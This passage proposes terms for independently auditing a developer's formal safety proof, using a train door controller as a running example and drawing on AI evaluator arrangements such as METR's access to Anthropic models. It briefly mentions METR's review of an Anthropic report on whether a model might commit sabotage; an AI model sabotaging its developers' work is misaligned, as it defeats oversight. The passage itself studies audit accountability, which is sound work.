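Before the audit starts, the developer should list its secrets. In his book outline, Schulman complains that protective orders tend to treat a company's source code as one big secret and pay too little attention to the particular secrets in it. For each group of files, the developer would write a line on what a rival could build with them. The list will take time to write, and someone will forget a file. The developer should have ten days to add any missing file, which would stay confidential in the meantime. Courts don't usually require such a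 list for source code. The argument for it is that the developer has to commit to its reasons for secrecy before anyone knows what the auditor will find.

A regulator should be able to demand whatever the auditor sees, and should receive the full report automatically. Very little should go to the regulator alone, because an auditor can't vouch for a file they haven't read. One exception is another company's secret, such as the speed sensor's software, which the door manufacturer may have no right to show anyone. A regulator with legal powers could read the software and confirm in writing that the sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds. The auditor would list that as an assumption and name the regulator as its source. If no regulator has the power or skill to do this, the auditor can only measure the sensor. The written confirmation has no obvious precedent, but the AI Act already gives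 authorities the kind of access it would need.

| Files | Public | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, definitions, assumptions, tool versions | Yes, with approved descriptions of sensitive definitions | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the installed program; commitment to the secret files | Yes | Yes, with the random number | Yes, with the random number |
| Source code, model, invariants, proof scripts | No | Yes | On demand |
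| Build records and logs | The auditor's summary | Yes | On demand |
| Full audit report | With permitted redactions | Yes | Yes |
| Another supplier's secret files | No | If the supplier agrees | Yes, where the law allows |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Whoever bears the risk should choose instead, which for the doors is the rail operator. The developer should pay, since it profits from the claim, but the two sides should agree the fee in advance and deposit it with a third party, who pays the auditor whatever the result. ONR already leaves the choice of assessor to the nuclear operator, and Delaware's default standard uses a neutral agent, though only to keep the computer that holds the source code.

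AI developers and their evaluators have not settled how to fund evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva, 2026). Evaluators that refuse fees can still receive other benefits. METR's *Featured Research* page, for example, lists access and tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A door manufacturer might similarly lend its auditor a test train, which is harmless if the audit report mentions it.

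Developers with many customers could face repeated requests for the same audit. Adelard's manufacturers worried about this even in the small nuclear market. One audit should serve every customer, with later customers paying only for answers to new questions. The first buyer may want a favourable report because it has already decided to install the product. For a cloud service with millions of customers, it would not make sense for any single buyer to choose the auditor, so a regulator or an industry body would have to. The developer could object to a candidate because of a specific conflict of interest, but not because the candidate is strict.

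### Conflicts of interest and later work

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The access terms for a safety proof can likewise bar auditors from holding equity in the developer, and extend the bar to its competitors. Auditors should also disclose their paid work in the field over the past five years, as the Northern California model order requires of court experts.

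Limits on later work are harder to write. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. So few people are skilled in formal verification that such a ban could leave nobody to audit the second company.

A recent federal patent case in Delaware suggests a narrower rule. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Choe-Groves (2026) kept a company's sensitive files from its rival's founder and in-house lawyer, because those two made all the rival's competitive decisions. But she refused to bar the rival's outside lawyers from patent work for two years. Neither of them handled the rival's patents, and the bar would have restricted their future work.

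Her test, applied to each person separately, is whether they help to decide what a competitor makes or charges. An auditor who does not should be free to audit another door manufacturer the next month, but for a year they should not design a competing controller or help to patent one.

The auditor should also agree not to take a job with the developer for a year, since someone hoping for an offer may write a more favourable report. This restriction goes beyond the court orders. Some experts will refuse to sign it, and it may be hard to enforce in California, whose law voids most agreements that restrict where people may work. If so, the auditor should at least disclose any job talks with the developer, and the operator could then ask for a second opinion.

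### The workspace

The auditor needs two copies of the files on one computer. The first stays unchanged, which can be checked against its hashes. The auditor may alter the second to try a slower sensor, or to break the program deliberately and see whether the proof still passes. The computer should have the compiler and build scripts, a proof checker of the auditor's choice, and enough memory to run the checker overnight. The auditor may take away test results, lists of axioms and ordinary notes, but not the source code or long passages of the proof.

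Court orders already allow searching and, in some cases, running tools, so the main addition is the editable copy. The untouched copy addresses Ford's concern about tracking an expert's changes.

The developer may watch the room to stop anyone from copying the code, but should not watch the screen or read the search history. Otherwise it would learn what the auditor suspects and could prepare an answer before the auditor asks.

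Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists precautions that include automatic detection of unauthorised access, escalation of any alert still unresolved after 12 hours, and security tests at least once a year.

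An auditor of a safety proof should have similar precautions, but keeping the code off the auditor's own network is safer still. If the auditor worked at the developer's site or its lawyers' office, a thief who broke into the auditor's systems would find only notes and results. The auditor's contract should also keep the code from the customer's own staff, as the order in the Micron dispute did, according to Nixon Peabody.

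Auditors also need to talk to the people who wrote the code. METR has proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff, as Reuters reported in October. That month OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva.

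An outsider can't settle that dispute, but a contract can make a similar one less likely. It should name the subjects staff may discuss with the auditor, let them do so without a manager present, and forbid the developer from punishing anyone for it. The developer should send its staff this clause, because employees who haven't seen it will assume the usual secrecy rules apply. An engineer might still mention an unrelated secret, but the auditor's duty of confidentiality covers conversations as well as files.

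### Time and repeat audits

The audit should begin on the day the proof first replays in the workspace. If it began on the day the developer delivered the files, missing libraries could use up the auditor's time. Each day the developer is late with a file should add a day to the audit.

The 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard are a reasonable minimum for anything complicated. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and evaluators have an interest in generous deadlines, but 20 days is not generous for a large proof. Three people each reading 100 lines a day, the rate the Ford plaintiffs' expert considered realistic, could read 6,000 lines in that time, which is less than 2% of the Nitro proof.

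A better clause would base the access period on the number of lines of definitions, assumptions and theorem statements that a person has to read, at a rate of 100 lines per reader per day. Three readers would need 30 days for 9,000 lines, plus time for experiments and measurements. If developers worry that this gives the auditor a reason to stretch the work, a fixed fee would ensure that the auditor gains nothing by taking longer.

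When the product changes, someone has to repeat part of the audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, as saying of its GPT-4 tests that it would need to experiment on the final version before anyone could reliably judge that version's risks. More recently, METR reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's model might commit sabotage. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR promises an updated review if later changes to the public version materially affect its opinion, and an appendix describes how its two reviews differ.

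Much of the repeat auditing of a safety proof can be automatic. Every software release should trigger a new replay of the proof, which a sealed server could sign so that nobody has to take the developer's word for it. The controller that waited for three non-zero readings would fail this replay. A human auditor should return when the developer changes the specification, the assumptions, the proof tools or any hardware that the assumptions describe. The automatic replay would miss the cheaper sensor, so the manufacturer must report any new part. Small changes would then take little time to audit, which answers the objection that repeat audits would delay urgent fixes. A developer could also release an urgent fix first and have the auditor examine it within a month, as long as it tells customers that the audit doesn't cover the new version yet.

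### Publishing the report

Anthropic's terms with METR are the best starting point for publication. They allow redactions only in set categories, which include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. For a safety proof, the permitted reasons could be:

- a trade secret on the developer's original list, if a rival could use the passage to build something
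- a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, for at most 90 days
- personal data or legally privileged information
- another company's secrets.

Nobody should be able to redact the auditor's answers to the three audit questions, or anything that the terms have already made public.

Some redactions will still be contentious. In Financial Express, an opinion piece by a start-up investor suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold where publication could cause harm. The company could correct errors and supply more evidence, while the evaluator kept control of the conclusions. This is a sensible division of labour, but the proposal gives no timetable, and a company could bury a report by arguing about it for a year. The two sides should name the reviewer when they sign the contract and agree a procedure like this, in working days:

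1. On day 0, the auditor sends the developer a draft.
2. By day 10, the developer sends corrections and marks the passages it wants removed. For each passage, it gives one of the permitted reasons and describes the harm.
3. By day 13, the auditor decides which corrections to accept and which redactions to dispute.
4. By day 20, the reviewer reads the disputed passages under a duty of secrecy and decides how much of each to remove.
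5. On day 23, the auditor publishes.

If the reviewer is late, the auditor publishes on time with the disputed passages blacked out and restores them later if necessary. A developer that misses the day-ten deadline can no longer request redactions, except for personal data, another company's secrets and flaws that attackers could use.

Suppose the draft on the door controller contains this sentence: "The proof holds for sensor intervals of up to 0.27 seconds, because the doors lock at the first reading above zero." The manufacturer wants to remove all of it. The reviewer would keep the first half, because a rail operator needs it when ordering a replacement sensor and a rival can't use it to build anything. The reviewer could remove the second half, which describes how the controller works, if the manufacturer had listed that method as a secret.

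A developer might object that a reviewer's mistake can't be undone once a secret is published. The three days before publication give the developer time to ask a judge for an emergency order about a single passage while the rest of the report appears. The reviewer is also one more person who learns confidential information, but sees only the disputed passages.

The auditor should publish a note of what is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is a good model. It reports that METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. METR also tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. The note on a safety proof should give the reason for each redaction and any disagreement about it, and list the files the auditor requested but did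 not get. It should also explain how the redactions affect the conclusions, which, according to Mowshowitz, Apollo may do at OpenAI.

The terms should also prevent a developer from quietly withdrawing when an audit goes badly. In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let companies withdraw without any public notice until they had approved the use of their non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, but METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot for robust accountability. Letting companies withdraw this way was understandable because a pilot needs volunteers. If the product is already on sale, the developer should announce the audit at the start. If the audit stops early, the auditor should be free to say when it stopped and who stopped it.

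### Reporting a hazard

If the doors can unlock on a moving train, twenty-three days is too long to wait before telling the rail authority. The auditor needs the right to tell it immediately, even if the rest of the contract requires secrecy.

NHTSA (2016) recommended a clause of this kind for American lawsuits about vehicles. It asked parties and courts to state in every protective order and settlement that people may give the agency relevant safety information. Some of the 124 public comments on the draft called this unnecessary, since manufacturers already had to report certain information and the agency could demand more. NHTSA replied that it had to know about a problem before it could ask, and that manufacturers did not always report accurately or on time. Several people had told the agency that confidentiality terms stopped them from sharing anything.

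The recommendation is only guidance, and it concerns litigation. Some state laws go further. Florida forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard, and its law also covers contracts that conceal one. Texas presumes that the public may see court records about dangers to health or safety, including some unfiled documents. A private audit contract elsewhere may have neither safeguard, so it needs its own clause on disclosing hazards.

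American trade-secret law helps too. Under a 2016 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, individuals are immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include a secret in a court filing under seal. Someone who sues an employer for retaliating against such a report may give the secret to their own lawyer and use it in the case under seal.

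Suppose an engineer on the audit team finds the slow sensor. If the train's approval depends on a reading every 0.1 seconds, she can reasonably suspect a violation and send the relevant lines of code to the authority. If no rule mentions the sensor, the immunity may not apply, even though the doors are just as dangerous. The immunity also doesn't let her warn the rail operator or a journalist. It doesn't excuse unlawful access, so she would be at risk if she had broken into a folder that the contract put off limits.

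The immunity has two further gaps. It covers "an individual", so it may not protect her audit firm. It also mentions only trade secret law, so the manufacturer could still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. A judge might refuse to enforce an agreement that hides a danger to the public, but few auditors would want to rely on that.

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee about confidential information, or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. For this purpose, contractors and consultants count as employees. An employer can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from a person who did not receive this notice, but can still sue for its actual loss.

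The contract should therefore protect the firm as well as its staff, and cover the reporting of any defect that the auditor reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure someone, whether or not it breaks a law. The auditor should notify the authority, the manufacturer and the operator on the same day. The operator needs only a practical warning, such as an instruction to lock the doors by hand before departure, and not the code.

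The manufacturer will fear false alarms and want to discuss each finding first, as Adelard's assessors did. Same-day notice to the authority still allows that discussion. The report is confidential, so a mistake should do limited damage, whereas a delay could lead to a passenger being injured.

### Breach and refusal

An expert who makes a careless mistake should correct it and pay for any loss the developer can prove, up to a limit their insurance will cover. Liability for deliberate theft should have no limit. Under the terms TrueAllele's owner first offered, a slip like the saved list of file names in the VideoShare case might have cost $1 million. Federal law is already a serious deterrent to theft, with prison terms of up to ten years for stealing a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner.

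The developer can break the contract too, for example by supplying the wrong version of the code or punishing an engineer who spoke to the auditor. The auditor should be able to publish that fact, and the operator should be able to recover the cost of a new audit. The independent reviewer could also hear accusations of breach within ten days, while work on the report continues, so that a developer can't use an accusation to delay an unfavourable report.

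Some developers will refuse to sign these terms. Suppose that 80 out of 100 developers who claim a safety proof have a sound one, and that 30% of those refuse an audit to protect their secrets. Of the 20 with a faulty proof, 60% refuse. Then 24 developers with sound proofs and 12 with faulty ones refuse, so a refusal lowers the chance that a developer's proof is sound from 80% to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a refusal is fairly weak evidence of a faulty proof, even if developers with faulty proofs are twice as likely to refuse.

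So a customer should give the unaudited proof no weight, without assuming that the doors are dangerous, and should ask for other evidence, such as the extra testing that ONR suggests when a manufacturer withholds its code. Testing can show only that the doors rarely fail, which is weaker than the proof's claim that they never do.

A developer that withholds access to protect a legitimate secret loses only the credit for a claim that nobody outside has checked. It can still sell the product on the basis of its tests. It could fairly complain of being punished if the customer had demanded unreasonable access, such as the right to publish the code. If both sides agree to ask, the independent reviewer could also decide whether the demand was unreasonable.

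### The terms for the train doors

| Clause | Terms for the door controller |
|---|---|
| Public files | Specification: whenever the true speed is above 1 km/h, the doors are locked. "Locked" means the bolt is fully home. Assumptions: exact sensor, immediate locks, a reading every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of at most 1 m/s². Also tool versions, uncovered code, both fingerprints and the auditor's conclusions |
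| Auditor's files | Source code, model, invariant, proof scripts, build records and all logs |
| Regulator's files | The same on demand, the full report, and the sensor supplier's software where the law allows |
| Auditor | A proof expert and a rail engineer, chosen by the operator; fixed fee from the manufacturer, held by a third party |
| Conflicts | No shares in the manufacturer or its rivals; five years of paid work disclosed; for one year, no job with the manufacturer and no design or patent work on door controllers; audits of rivals allowed |
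| Workspace | Offline computer at the manufacturer's lawyers' office, with an untouched copy and an editable one; private interviews with the programmers |
| Measurements | One train for three days, to time the sensor and locks and copy the installed program |
| Time | 15 working days from the first successful replay, plus a day for each day a file is late |
| Repeat audits | Automatic replay for every release; new audit after a change to the specification, assumptions, proof tools, sensor or locks; sensor timed every year |
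| Comments and redactions | Manufacturer's comments by day 10; redactions only for the four permitted reasons |
| Disputes | A retired judge with an engineer as adviser; decision by day 20, report on day 23 |
| Public note | Reason for each redaction, any disagreement, and files requested but not supplied |
| Hazards | Same-day notice to the rail authority, manufacturer and operator; no penalty for an honest mistake |
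| Breach | Proven losses up to £500,000 for carelessness; no limit for deliberate theft; cost of a new audit if the manufacturer supplies the wrong files |
| Refusal | No credit for the proof; the operator relies on tests and fits a separate device that holds the doors shut while the wheels turn |
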